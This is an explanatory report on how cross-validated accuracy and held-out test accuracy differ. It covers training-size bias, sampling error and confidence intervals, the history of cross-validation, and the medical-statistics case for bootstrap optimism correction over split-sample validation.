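# Cross-Validation on Training Data versus a Held-Out Test Set: When the Difference Matters for Accuracy Estimates

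## What are cross-validation and a held-out test set?

Cross-validation and held-out testing both estimate how often a predictive model will be right on new cases. In both, the analyst sets aside some examples with known answers, fits the model to the rest, and counts how many of the set-aside answers the model predicts correctly. Held-out testing does this once, while cross-validation repeats it with each part of the data set aside in turn and averages the results. Many projects produce both estimates, and the two seldom match exactly.

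### Accuracy and overfitting

In supervised classification, each example has a description, such as the words of an email, and a label, which is the right answer from a fixed list such as "spam" and "not spam". A learning algorithm uses a set of labelled examples, called the training set, to produce a model, which is a rule for predicting labels from descriptions. This step is called fitting or training. Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before fitting, such as the depth of a decision tree.

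Accuracy is the share of cases that the model labels correctly, and the error rate is the remainder, so an accuracy of 82.5% means an error rate of 17.5%. Users want to know the generalisation error, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* defines as the expected loss on a random future example. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the generalisation error is the long-run proportion of wrong answers on new cases. Nobody can observe it directly, because those cases have not arrived yet.

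Accuracy on the training set is a poor substitute for accuracy on new cases. *Cross-validation*, in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the labels it has seen. It would get a perfect score on the training set but predict nothing useful about other data. One-nearest-neighbour classification comes close to this. It stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar stored example. Each training example is most similar to itself, so the training accuracy is 100% (unless two identical examples carry different labels). If the labels came from tossing a fair coin, the training accuracy would still be 100%, but the accuracy on new cases would be 50%.

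Less extreme models have a milder form of the same problem. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) attributes it to noise in the training data, which influences both the fitting and the score. A model fits accidents of the sample along with real patterns, and fitting the accidents, called overfitting, improves its score only on that sample. The resulting gap between training error and error on new data has been called "optimism" since a 1986 paper by the statistician Bradley Efron. As a model becomes more complex, its training error falls, eventually to zero. Its test error usually falls at first too, while the added complexity still captures real patterns, and then rises. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2005) give the usual, simpler rule that test error rises as training error falls. The training score cannot show where test error starts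 to rise. As course notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out, the model with the lowest loss on the sample may be good or may have been very lucky.

### The hold-out procedure

The remedy is to score the model on examples that were not used to fit it. The analyst first shuffles the labelled examples and sets a random part aside as the test set. In the simple version that Raschka gives to beginners, the analyst then fits a model to the training data, has it predict the labels of the test set, and counts the wrong predictions.

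The scikit-learn guide does this with a classic data set of 150 irises, with their measurements and species. It sets aside 60 flowers, fits a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries) to the other 90, and gets an accuracy of 0.96 on the 60.

This works for the same reason that an opinion poll works. The set-aside examples are a random sample of the cases the model might be used on, and the average over a random sample estimates the average over the whole. Lei notes that the estimate is unbiased if the sample is independent of the fitting. Under that condition, any fitting method is allowed, or as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* puts it, "anything goes on the training set".

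Holding out a test set has two drawbacks. Sixty of the 150 irises were not used to train the model, and a different random draw of 60 would probably have given a somewhat different score.

### Cross-validation, step by step

Cross-validation reduces both costs by repeating the hold-out procedure. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, define it in just this way, as the average of several hold-out estimates from different splits of the same data. The commonest scheme is k-fold cross-validation:

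1. Divide the training set at random into k parts of equal size, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside and fit a model to the other k − 1 folds.
3. Have that model predict the labels in the fold set aside, and record its accuracy.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, fitting a fresh model every time.
5. Average the k accuracies.

Take 200 labelled examples and five folds of 40. Each model learns from 160 examples and faces the 40 it has not seen. Suppose the five models get 33, 35, 31, 34 and 32 of their 40 right. The fold accuracies are then 82.5%, 87.5%, 77.5%, 85% and 80%, and their average is 82.5%. Counting all the predictions together gives the same answer, 165 correct out of 200. (The two calculations agree because the folds are equal. With 9 right out of 10 in one fold and 21 out of 30 in another, the average of the accuracies is 80%, while the pooled figure is 75%.)

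Each example has now been used once for testing and four times for fitting. The procedure fitted five models, each to 160 of the 200 examples, and the analyst usually discards all five. The analyst then fits a sixth model to all 200 examples and puts that one into use. The 82.5% therefore comes from testing the first five models, not the sixth. How well it estimates the sixth model's accuracy is a harder question than it looks, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) devote *Cross-validation* to it.

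The analyst chooses the number of folds, k. In leave-one-out cross-validation, k equals the number of examples, so a dataset of 200 examples requires 200 models, each fitted to 199 examples and tested on the remaining one. Each model trains on nearly all the data, but fitting them all can take a long time. Leave-p-out cross-validation sets aside every possible group of p examples in turn, which requires 19,900 models for pairs among 200 examples. Five or ten folds are a common compromise, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends them over leave-one-out as a general rule.

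Splitting data into folds without regard to class can cause problems when one class is rare. The scikit-learn guide gives an example with 50 cases, 45 of one class and 5 of the other, listed in order of class. Cutting the list into three folds without shuffling puts all five rare cases in the last fold, so the model tested on that fold is trained on none. Stratified k-fold keeps the class proportions roughly equal across folds, giving them 2, 2 and 1 rare cases. The guide warns that this also makes scores vary less from fold to fold than they otherwise would, which hides some of the variability that comes from having only five rare cases.

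### Three scores that people confuse

Suppose the analyst in the example started with 250 labelled examples and set 50 aside as a held-out test set before doing anything else. The analyst can now compute three accuracies.

| Score | Examples scored | Model making the predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | The 200 training examples | The sixth model, fitted to those same 200 | 196 of 200, or 98% |
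| Cross-validated accuracy | The same 200, each while set aside | Five models, each fitted to 160 | 165 of 200, or 82.5% |
| Test accuracy | The 50 put away at the start | The sixth model | 40 of 50, or 80% |

"Accuracy on the training data" could mean either the 98% or the 82.5%, as both come from the same 200 examples. They differ in whether the model had seen an example's label before predicting it. Training accuracy measures how closely the model fits examples it has already seen, so it is of little use for predicting accuracy on new ones. Cross-validation accuracy and held-out test accuracy are both meant to estimate accuracy on new examples.

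### Names for the data

*Learning Phases*, a chapter of the online textbook All Models Are Wrong, warns that books on the subject use "training", "testing" and "validation" inconsistently. Software products are inconsistent too. The statistics package JMP uses the validation set to assess a model's predictive ability and the test set for a final, independent assessment. Iguazio, which sells a machine-learning platform, calls the data for comparing models the "test set" and the data for the final evaluation the "holdout set", and adds that the two are often the same in practice. Many neural network researchers compare models on a "development set" or "dev set". Arlot and Celisse's survey uses "hold-out" for the procedure of splitting the data once and "validation sample" for the part set aside. scikit-learn elsewhere uses the terms in the more common way, but it labels its cross-validation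 results "test_score" even when there is no held-out test set.

It is safer to classify data by how it was used than by its name. Training data are the examples used to fit a model. Validation data are the examples used to compare models and choose between them, and in cross-validation each fold takes a turn in this role. A held-out test set consists of examples that were used for neither purpose and were scored once, at the end. A "test set" that a team used to compare twenty models is therefore validation data.

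### Using both together

Choosing a model and reporting its accuracy are different jobs. Slides at UMass separate them as model selection (estimating the performance of several models in order to pick one) and model assessment (estimating the error of the one picked). With plenty of data an analyst can give each job its own examples by splitting three ways, perhaps 150 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The drawback, according to scikit-learn, is that this drastically reduces the number of examples left for learning, and that the choice can hang on one random split. Cross-validation removes the need for a separate validation set. The usual workflow combines it with a held-out test set:

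1. Put the test set away. The UMass slides recommend a "vault".
2. Cross-validate every candidate on the training set.
3. Pick the candidate with the best cross-validated score and fit it once more, to the whole training set.
4. Score that model on the test set, once, and report the result.

If the candidates are ten possible depths for a decision tree and there are five folds, the second step fits 50 models and the third fits one more. The cross-validated scores are used only to choose the depth. The reported accuracy comes from the test set, because the winner's cross-validated score is the best of ten and so tends to be too high.

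### The assumption behind both

In both procedures, the hidden examples can stand in for new cases if the new cases come from the same population as the data and are independent of it. Statisticians usually assume that the examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed source. Arlot and Celisse see this modest requirement as the main attraction of cross-validation, because it applies to almost any algorithm without a theory of how the data arose or a formula for the noise.

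Both methods assume that examples are independent and identically distributed, which is rarely true in practice, according to scikit-learn's documentation. The spam that a filter meets next year will come from senders who have changed their methods. A clinic may supply ten scans of each patient, so a random split puts scans of the same person on both sides. A change in the population is especially troublesome because neither cross-validation nor a held-out test set can reveal it. Both take their hidden examples from the same collection as the training examples.

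### Where the methods came from

Statisticians and psychologists invented cross-validation, though Shalizi (2025) complains in the notebook *Cross-Validation* that many people credit computer scientists. In a 1931 educational study, Selmer Larson split a sample at random to see how much a regression equation's performance would drop on data not used to fit it. In 1941 Paul Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, recounts this early work and describes the cautious statistician who sets part of the sample aside unseen and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought sounded overconfident.

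Stone read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024) credits it with the first definition of leave-one-out. Stone himself credited the first clear general statement to Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who had written in 1968 that testing on each case in turn "squeezes the data almost dry". His own contribution was to use the method to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. Seymour Geisser reached the same idea independently and called it "predictive sample reuse". Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, objected that a single split suits only fairly large samples and fails to extract all the information in the data. He also observed that statisticians who make predictions risk being shown wrong, because a "sly client" can withhold some of the data and check, whereas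 estimates of unobservable parameters can't be checked this way. Arlot and Celisse also trace the k-fold version to Geisser, as an alternative to leave-one-out that takes less computation.

### When the two scores disagree

In the example with 250 cases, cross-validation gave an accuracy of 82.5% and the test set gave 80%. Cross-validation also gave the higher score on the iris data, with a mean accuracy of 0.98 from five folds on all 150 flowers, against 0.96 on the 60 held out. Gaps of this size may be due to chance or to slight differences in what the two scores measure. Other possible causes are that somebody used one of the scores to pick the best of many models, information from the test data leaked into training, the test cases come from another population, or earlier results on the same test set shaped the model.

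## Why do the two scores differ when nothing has gone wrong?

Suppose an analyst has 400 training examples and a separate test set, chooses one algorithm and its hyperparameters in advance, and doesn't use the test set until the end. Both sets come from the same population as future cases. The cross-validated accuracy will still differ from the test accuracy, for three reasons. First, the models in cross-validation learn from fewer examples than the final model does. Second, they are different models from the final one, which may be better or worse than average for its training size. Third, and usually by far the most important, each score is based on a limited number of cases, so it is partly luck.

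### Fewer examples to learn from

In five-fold cross-validation on 400 examples, each model trains on only 320. More training data usually improves a model, and a learning curve shows by how much, plotting accuracy against the number of training examples. For example, if an algorithm's average accuracy with n training examples is 0.90 − 1/√n, that average is 85% with 400 examples and approaches 90% as n grows.

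| Procedure | Examples per model | Expected accuracy | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, final model | 400 | 85.0% | none |
| Leave-one-out | 399 | 85.0% | less than 0.01 |
| Ten-fold | 360 | 84.7% | 0.3 |
| Five-fold | 320 | 84.4% | 0.6 |
| Two-fold | 200 | 82.9% | 2.1 |

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the general result behind these figures, which appears in Arlot and Celisse's survey. On average, a cross-validated score equals the expected performance of a model trained on the reduced number of examples. It is therefore an unbiased estimate of the performance of a slightly worse model than the one that goes into use.

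If training-set size is the only cause of the difference, cross-validated accuracy should be slightly below test accuracy. If it is clearly above, training-set size cannot explain the difference, and the analyst should look for another cause.

The gap depends on how steeply the learning curve is still rising. Suppose the error exceeds its eventual minimum by C/nᵃ, where C and a are constants. K-fold cross-validation then overstates the error by C/nᵃ × [(1 − 1/K)⁻ᵃ − 1]. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) derives this for models that learn slowly (a below one half) and shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(K × nᵃ), so doubling the number of folds roughly halves it. In the example, a is one half, and five-fold cross-validation understates accuracy by about 12% of the remaining distance to 90%. That is 1.7 points with 50 examples and 0.1 with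 10,000.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani distinguish several cases for how the gap changes as the number of examples, n, grows. If the number of features stays fixed, the gap typically shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible compared with random variation. If the number of features grows too, as when a laboratory measures more genes on more patients, the gap can settle at a constant value unless the analyst also increases the number of folds. In *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022) proved that the estimate can stay wrong even for algorithms whose output changes little when one training example changes. Their examples include common methods such as penalised fitting and stochastic gradient descent, and they recommend a corrected version of the K-fold score.

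A simulation by Bates and colleagues shows the gap at a small sample size. They fitted logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to 100 cases with 20 features. The fitted models had an average error of 28.7% on new cases. Ten-fold cross-validation, with 90 cases per model, put the error at 30.4%, and a single split with 80 cases for training put it at 33.3%. (One sentence in their paper has cross-validated error typically coming out too small, but their tables and their appendix on bias show the opposite.)

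The 33.3% is too high only as an estimate for a model fitted to all 100 cases. A held-out score has no training-size bias unless the analyst replaces the scored model with one refitted to all the data, including the test cases, before putting it into use. Some hosted services do this.

### This model or the average model

If a hundred laboratories each collected 400 examples from the same population and ran the same algorithm on them, they would end up with a hundred different models. One might be right on 86% of new cases and another on 84%, because some training sets happen to be more informative than others.

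A fitted model's own error is its long-run error rate on new cases. The average error is the mean of that rate over models fitted to all possible training sets of the same size from the population. A hospital about to use a model cares about that model's own error, while a researcher comparing algorithms cares about the average.

Testing the fitted model on held-out data gives a direct estimate of that model's own error. Cross-validation never tests the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that, in one classical setting, a laboratory with an unusually poor model is no more likely than others to get an unusually poor cross-validated score.

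The setting is linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares. The outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance, and the score is the average squared error. The proof takes four steps:

1. Add any linear function of the features to all the outcomes. Least squares absorbs it. The predictions for the held-out cases shift by exactly as much as the held-out outcomes do, so the prediction errors stay the same, and so does the cross-validated score.
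2. Choose the added function to be the negative of the final fitted model. What remains of each outcome is its residual, the difference between the outcome and the model's fitted value. The cross-validated score is therefore a function of the residuals alone.
3. The final model's own error depends on the data only through its fitted coefficients. It equals the variance of the noise plus a term for how far the coefficients lie from the true ones.
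4. With normal noise, the fitted coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent once the features are given. This is a textbook result.

So the cross-validated score and the final model's own error are also independent, given the features. Bates and colleagues point out that if two laboratories had the same feature values but different outcomes because of noise, each could estimate its own model's error equally well from the other's cross-validated score.

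The cross-validated score estimates the average error across training sets better than it estimates the fitted model's own error. A model's own error varies between training sets because of noise in the outcomes and differences in the sampled feature values. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, n, the variance due to the outcomes is of order 1/n, while the variance due to the features is only of order 1/n². Cross-validation therefore cannot detect almost all of the variation in a model's error around the average. In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, the correlation between the cross-validated score and the model's own error was below 1%. The theorem also covers the bootstrap (which resamples the data with replacement) and a held-out score when the analyst refits the model afterwards.

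The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and the paper presents it as a special case. In simulations of logistic regression, the correlation was still small but larger than for least squares, and cross-validation estimated the average error only slightly more precisely than it did the fitted model's error. With ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, the correlation rose to as much as 15%. The paper suggests that a penalised model overfits less, so the data retain more information about its errors. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of cases grows, the fitted model's error and the average error converge so quickly that the difference between them becomes negligible compared with random variation.

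Random forests seem to behave the opposite way. A random forest classifies by letting many decision trees vote, each grown on a random resample of the data. In *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) simulated two equally common classes with either 10 or 100 features, a fifth or a tenth of them informative, and repeated every setting 1,000 times. For logistic regression, as in the earlier finding, four-fold cross-validation was closer to the average error than to the error of the fitted model. For forests of 500 trees, cross-validation and the other estimates they tried, including a separate test set, were closer to the error of the fitted forest. Across 20 data sets of 50 cases each, forests with a high cross-validated error also tended to have a high true error, while logistic regression showed no such pattern.

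This result calls for some caution. Krupkin and Hardin say they drew a new distance between the classes for each repetition, so some repetitions were easier than others. An estimate could then follow the fitted model's error simply because both depend on how hard the problem is. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since logistic regression was apparently fitted to the same data and didn't show the pattern. But all the evidence comes from simulations with uncorrelated features, and the differences between the estimates and either kind of error were always below one percentage point.

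Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared estimates across many more algorithms and data sets. Whether an estimate came closer to the average error or to the error of the model at hand depended more on the learning algorithm and the data than on how the data were split. They expect the difference to be negligible for algorithms that learn quickly, but it may be substantial for flexible ones such as random forests with many features. The claim that cross-validation estimates the average error rather than the error of the model at hand has therefore been proved for least squares and is a reasonable guess for closely related methods, but it can't be assumed for cross-validation in general.

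### Luck in the test cases

Chance has simpler arithmetic. Let p be the fitted model's true accuracy. Each test case is a draw that comes out right with probability p, and a single draw of this kind has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its square root, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error. About 95% of test scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For a model that is right 85% of the time, this gives:

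| Test cases | Standard error, in points | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | ±9.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ±0.7 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The size of the training set does not enter the formula, except through p.

A common complaint is that a model scored lower on the test set than in cross-validation. Suppose it scored 85% in cross-validation on 400 training examples but only 81% on 100 test cases. If its true accuracy were 85%, it would get 81 or fewer right about one time in six, so the test result is unremarkable. A score of 81 out of 100 is also compatible with any true accuracy from about 73% to 89%. The cross-validated score has a standard error too, which is 1.8 points for 400 cases by the same formula. Combining the two gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the difference, so the observed gap is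 one standard error wide. Training size makes the gap slightly more surprising, because the cross-validated score should have been 0.6 points lower than the test score, but the gap is still unremarkable.

If the cross-validated score of 85% were exact, a test set of about 300 cases would be enough to make a four-point drop hard to attribute to chance. Allowing for error in that score raises the number to about 1,300. Detecting the 0.6-point effect of training size would take about 14,000 test cases even with an exact cross-validated score, so most projects will never see that effect in a single pair of scores.

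The formula is an approximation, and it breaks down when the test set is tiny. In an experiment on radar measurements of cropland, Bates and colleagues drew 50 fields at random and classified them as corn or oats. They then built 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Intervals from a single split, with 40 fields for training and 10 for testing, missed the true error of the final model 35% of the time, nearly always by being too optimistic. The likely reason is easy to reconstruct. With a true error near 11%, a test of ten fields produces no mistakes at all about one time in three, and the interval then lies wholly below the truth. With no mistakes in the sample the simple standard error is exactly zero, which nobody should believe. (Their experiments used a transformed version of the formula that behaves better near zero, and even that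 was not enough.)

### Why cross-validated margins are too narrow

The calculation treated the 400 training examples like 400 test cases. This is the usual way to put a margin on a cross-validated score, but the margin is too narrow because the method assumes that errors on different cases are independent.

Two cases in the same fold face the same model, so if that model is poor, both suffer. Two cases in different folds face different models, but with five folds any two of these models share three quarters of their training data. Moreover, each of the two cases helped to train the model that was tested on the other. With v for the variance of a single error, s for the covariance between errors in the same fold and d for the covariance between errors in different folds, the variance of the cross-validated score is

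v/n + s(n/K − 1)/n + d(n − n/K)/n.

The usual margin of error includes only v/n and omits the covariances. Even small covariances matter because they are not divided by n. With 400 cases, five folds and an accuracy of 85%, v is 0.1275. If the covariances s and d are both 0.0005, the correlation between any two errors is only 0.4%, but including the covariances raises the variance from 0.00032 to 0.00082 and the standard error from 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

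Some analysts estimate the standard error from the spread of the fold accuracies instead. In the earlier 200-case example, dividing the standard deviation of the five fold accuracies by √5 gives 1.8 points, while the formula for independent cases gives 2.7. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance*, traces this method's bias to the covariance between errors in different folds. Such covariance moves all the fold accuracies up or down together, so their spread doesn't reflect it.

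Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can recover the missing part of the variance without bias for every population. Let m be the true mean error. Multiplying pairs of observed errors and averaging the products gives estimates of v + m², s + m² and d + m². The three weights in the variance formula, 1/n, (n/K − 1)/n and (n − n/K)/n, add up to one, so combining the estimates with these weights always gives the desired variance plus m². A single run of cross-validation offers no unbiased way to separate the two. The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that are biased but good enough, or procedures that do more than one ordinary run.

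How much the usual margin understates the uncertainty depends on the problem. Bates and colleagues tested a hard one with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the class. They fitted a penalised logistic regression and computed the usual 90% intervals. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be √2.65, or roughly 1.6, times as wide. If the same factor applied to the 85% accuracy estimate from 400 examples, its 95% margin would grow from 3.5 points to 5.6.

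The problem also occurs with less extreme data. In plain linear regression with ten cases per feature, the usual intervals missed about 1.5 times as often as intended. Bates and colleagues expect the intervals to improve with more cases per feature and with stronger penalties.

To fix this, they measure the error of cross-validation by experiment. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the remaining folds, fit a model to those same folds, and test it on the fold set aside. The squared difference between the cross-validated score and the test score includes both the error of cross-validation and chance variation from the test fold. They estimate the chance variation with the ordinary standard-error formula and subtract it. Averaging over every fold and many random splits gives an estimate of the typical error of cross-validation. In further runs with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals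 built this way missed 13% of the time, against 28% for the usual ones. The method requires fitting about a thousand times as many models, though in this example that still took only ten seconds on a personal computer. They call the method "nested cross-validation", but that name more often means a procedure for tuning hyperparameters, so this report uses the name "Bates interval" instead.

### Does the number of folds matter?

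More folds bring the training sets closer to full size but also make them overlap more. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, found that leave-one-out's reputation for high variance is largely undeserved, even though the greater overlap might be expected to make its score more variable.

They start from the fact that every example affects the score directly when it is tested and indirectly when it helps train the models tested on other examples. From this they derive an exact formula for the variance at any sample size. For K-fold cross-validation, the leading part of the formula is (V + T + 2G)/n, where V is the variance of an example's effect when tested, T is the variance of its effect on the fitted model's expected performance when used for training, and G is the covariance between the two effects. Under their conditions, the number of folds affects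 only terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Under some further conditions on the model, those terms make leave-one-out the least variable K-fold scheme.

K-fold has this property because it uses all examples equally. Repeated random splitting tests some examples more often than others by chance, which adds a second source of variance that O'Connell and Speiser call split noise. According to their analysis, an analyst who has enough compute for 50 fits should prefer one run with 50 folds to ten runs with five, again under conditions on the model.

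The margin for a fixed model uses p(1 − p)/n, which belongs to V, so it leaves out T and G. This omission does no harm when the algorithm minimises a smooth loss and the analyst reports that same loss, because T and G then vanish from the leading part. One example is logistic regression scored by log-loss, a penalty on the predicted probabilities. Accuracy is not a smooth loss, so an analyst who reports it cannot rely on this exception.

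Bates and colleagues had already seen a similar result in simulations of linear regression, where the number of folds made little difference to how far the usual margin fell short. The main effect of a larger K is therefore to reduce the training-size bias while making the computation longer.

### Which intervals hold up in practice

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods of computing a 95% interval for a model's error on 19 data sets, 18 of them simulated (some to resemble real tables) and one from a physics simulation. The main comparison covered linear and logistic regression, their penalised versions, decision trees and random forests. A second round tested the best methods on boosted trees, a neural network and a tuned penalised regression. Training samples ranged from 100 to 10,000 cases. For nearly every combination, the researchers drew 500 separate samples, computed the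 intervals on each, and checked them against the error on 100,000 further cases. The study took more than 135 years of processor time.

They dropped methods that missed far too often or gave needlessly wide intervals. The five that remained included the usual cross-validation interval and the plain hold-out interval. The usual cross-validation interval was narrow but missed the true error too often, particularly with decision trees, where it got worse as the number of folds increased. This does not contradict O'Connell and Speiser, whose result concerns the true variance of the score, not whether the usual formula estimates it accurately. A hold-out interval from a 90–10 split was wider but contained the true error about 91% of the time. Holding out a third of the data worked less well for trees and forests, and it got worse with larger samples because the interval narrowed but stayed centred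 on the error of a model trained on two thirds of the data.

Their recommendations depend on sample size:

| Sample | Method | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 cases | Bates interval | 25 repetitions with five folds |
| Up to about 100 cases | Conservative-Z | 25 pairs of half-samples, at least 10 splits in each half |
| Larger | Corrected resampled t | 25 random splits, 90% for training |
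| Larger | Conservative-Z | 10 pairs of half-samples, 5 splits in each half |

The corrected resampled t interval, which Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2003, requires the least computation of these. The analyst makes 25 random 90–10 splits and computes the variance of the 25 scores. If the splits were independent, dividing by 25 would give the variance of their average. Because they share most of their data, the method multiplies by 1/25 + 1/9 instead, where 1/9 is the ratio of test cases to training cases. This makes the interval almost twice as wide. More splits would shrink only the 1/25, which is sensible because resplitting the same data adds no new cases. The correction is a rule of thumb without a general proof, but it performed well in the benchmark.

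Conservative-Z, from the same 2003 paper, splits the data into two halves, estimates the error in each, and uses the difference between the two estimates to gauge the variance. Estimates from half the data vary more than estimates from all of it, so the intervals are somewhat too wide. In the benchmark, they had marginally better coverage than intervals from the corrected resampled t.

Both methods rely on repeated random splits, which O'Connell and Speiser find less efficient than K-fold. K-fold gives a more precise score for the same training size, while the corrected methods estimate more reliably how precise the score is.

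The benchmark's findings have limits. Three regression data sets had features such as extreme outliers, and every method did so badly on them under squared error that the paper analyses them separately. The paper examines tuning only briefly. Even the best intervals tended to do worse for algorithms with a large random element. The benchmark stops at 10,000 cases, and the paper describes a plain hold-out interval as increasingly reasonable above that size.

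## With little data, is it better to hold out a test set or to cross-validate everything?

An analyst with 10,000 cases can set aside 1,000 for testing and lose little. With 300 cases the loss matters, and specialists disagree about whether to hold out a test set. Machine-learning courses usually teach students to keep a test set untouched until the final evaluation. Many medical statisticians would instead fit the final model to all the patients and estimate its accuracy by resampling the same data, repeating every modelling step on each resample.

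Medical researchers often ignore this advice. Of the 119 studies in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a review of models for yes-or-no outcomes, 54 split their data, 39 of them at random. Thirty-nine studies used the bootstrap and 19 used cross-validation, with some overlap. In *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, random splitting was the most common method of internal validation, used for 44 models, compared with 36 for cross-validation and 17 for the bootstrap.

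### The case against splitting

Splitting the data leaves fewer patients to fit the model, which makes it worse, and few to test it, which makes its score noisy. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated both effects on 20,207 patients from CRASH-2, a clinical trial in trauma care. They used logistic regression to predict death in hospital within 28 days from four clinical predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten variables of pure noise. They measured performance with the c statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815.

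They then drew 500 samples at each of several sizes between 200 and 10,000 and split each sample 70–30, so a sample of 200 patients gave 140 for fitting and 60 for testing. In small samples, the c statistic was too high on the fitting data. On the test data it was too low on average and varied widely from sample to sample. Setting aside only a tenth of the patients made the test scores vary even more. Part of the shortfall is real, because a model fitted to 140 patients with ten useless predictors is worse than one fitted to 20,207.

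The two scores converged as the samples grew, which gives Collins and colleagues a second argument against splitting. They argue that once there are enough patients to split safely, overfitting is negligible, so the score on the fitting data is already about right and the test set adds nothing.

Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, argues that random splitting should be abolished. His extreme example is a leukaemia study that fitted a model to 44 patients and tested it on ten, three of whom relapsed. The model put those three in its high-risk group and the other seven in its low-risk group, giving a perfect c statistic of 1. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of this size and found that a mediocre model, with a true c statistic of 0.7, got a perfect score in 6% of them and did worse than chance in 15%.

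The number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome, limits how precise such a test can be. For a model with a true c statistic of 0.8, 95% of scores fell between 0.75 and 0.85 with 100 events, and between 0.78 and 0.82 with 500. Steyerberg asks for at least 100 events and 100 non-events in a validation study, and preferably more. If 30% of patients have the event, as in the leukaemia study, a test set made from a third of the data needs about 1,000 patients in total to reach that minimum. He considers the optimism of the training score negligible when there are more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors.

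A small test set doesn't protect against exaggeration either. Mammaprint, a 70-gene classifier for breast cancer, had a relative risk of 18 in its first study, which used 78 patients for development and 19 for validation. The figure was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial with 6,693. (Differences between the groups of women may explain some of the drop, but Steyerberg calls the early findings gross exaggerations.)

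Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, sets a higher threshold of about 20,000 subjects, or somewhat fewer if the predictors are strong. Below that, a second random split is likely to give a noticeably different result. For example, suppose two analysts each draw 100 test patients at random from the same 300, and their models are 85% accurate. Even if the models make identical mistakes, the two scores will differ by five points or more over a quarter of the time. With thousands of measurements per patient, as in genetics, the models differ too, which is why *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* calls a single split "very risky".

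Harrell has three further objections to splitting the data. If the procedure selects predictors, a split tests only one of the many models the procedure could have produced, whereas resampling tests the procedure itself and shows how often it selects different predictors. Researchers who dislike their test result sometimes ask for a new split and don't report the first. Researchers who recombine the two parts to fit a better final model have not tested that model. His textbook's ranking of validation methods, reproduced in *Model Validation using the Bootstrap*, places an undersized test sample just above no validation. The only method ranked lower is trying several validations and reporting the one that worked.

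The first of these objections carries less weight for a hospital that cares only about the one model it is going to use. (These critics are also less independent of one another than their number suggests, since Harrell is a co-author of the paper by Collins and colleagues.)

### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

Their preferred alternative keeps all the patients for fitting and estimates how much the training score flatters the model. For 300 patients, the steps that Collins and colleagues set out go as follows, with invented scores:

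1. Fit the model to all 300 patients and score it on the same 300. Suppose it gets 90%.
2. Draw 300 patients at random from the 300, with replacement. Some will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Repeat the whole modelling procedure on this resample, including any selection of predictors.
4. Score the new model on its own resample (say 91%) and on the original 300 patients (say 85%). The difference, six points, is one estimate of the optimism.
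5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences. Suppose the average is five points.
6. Subtract the average from the score in step 1, which leaves 85%.

The idea is that a resample relates to the original data as the original data relate to the population. If models fitted to resamples lose five points on the original data, the model fitted to the original data should lose about five points on new patients. Steyerberg and others earlier found 200 resamples enough, but Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500, given modern computers. In their trauma simulation, estimates from this method were closer to the large-sample model's performance than estimates from the split.

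They report that k-fold cross-validation often does about as well. But Harrell says it takes about 100 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, or about a thousand fits, to match the bootstrap.

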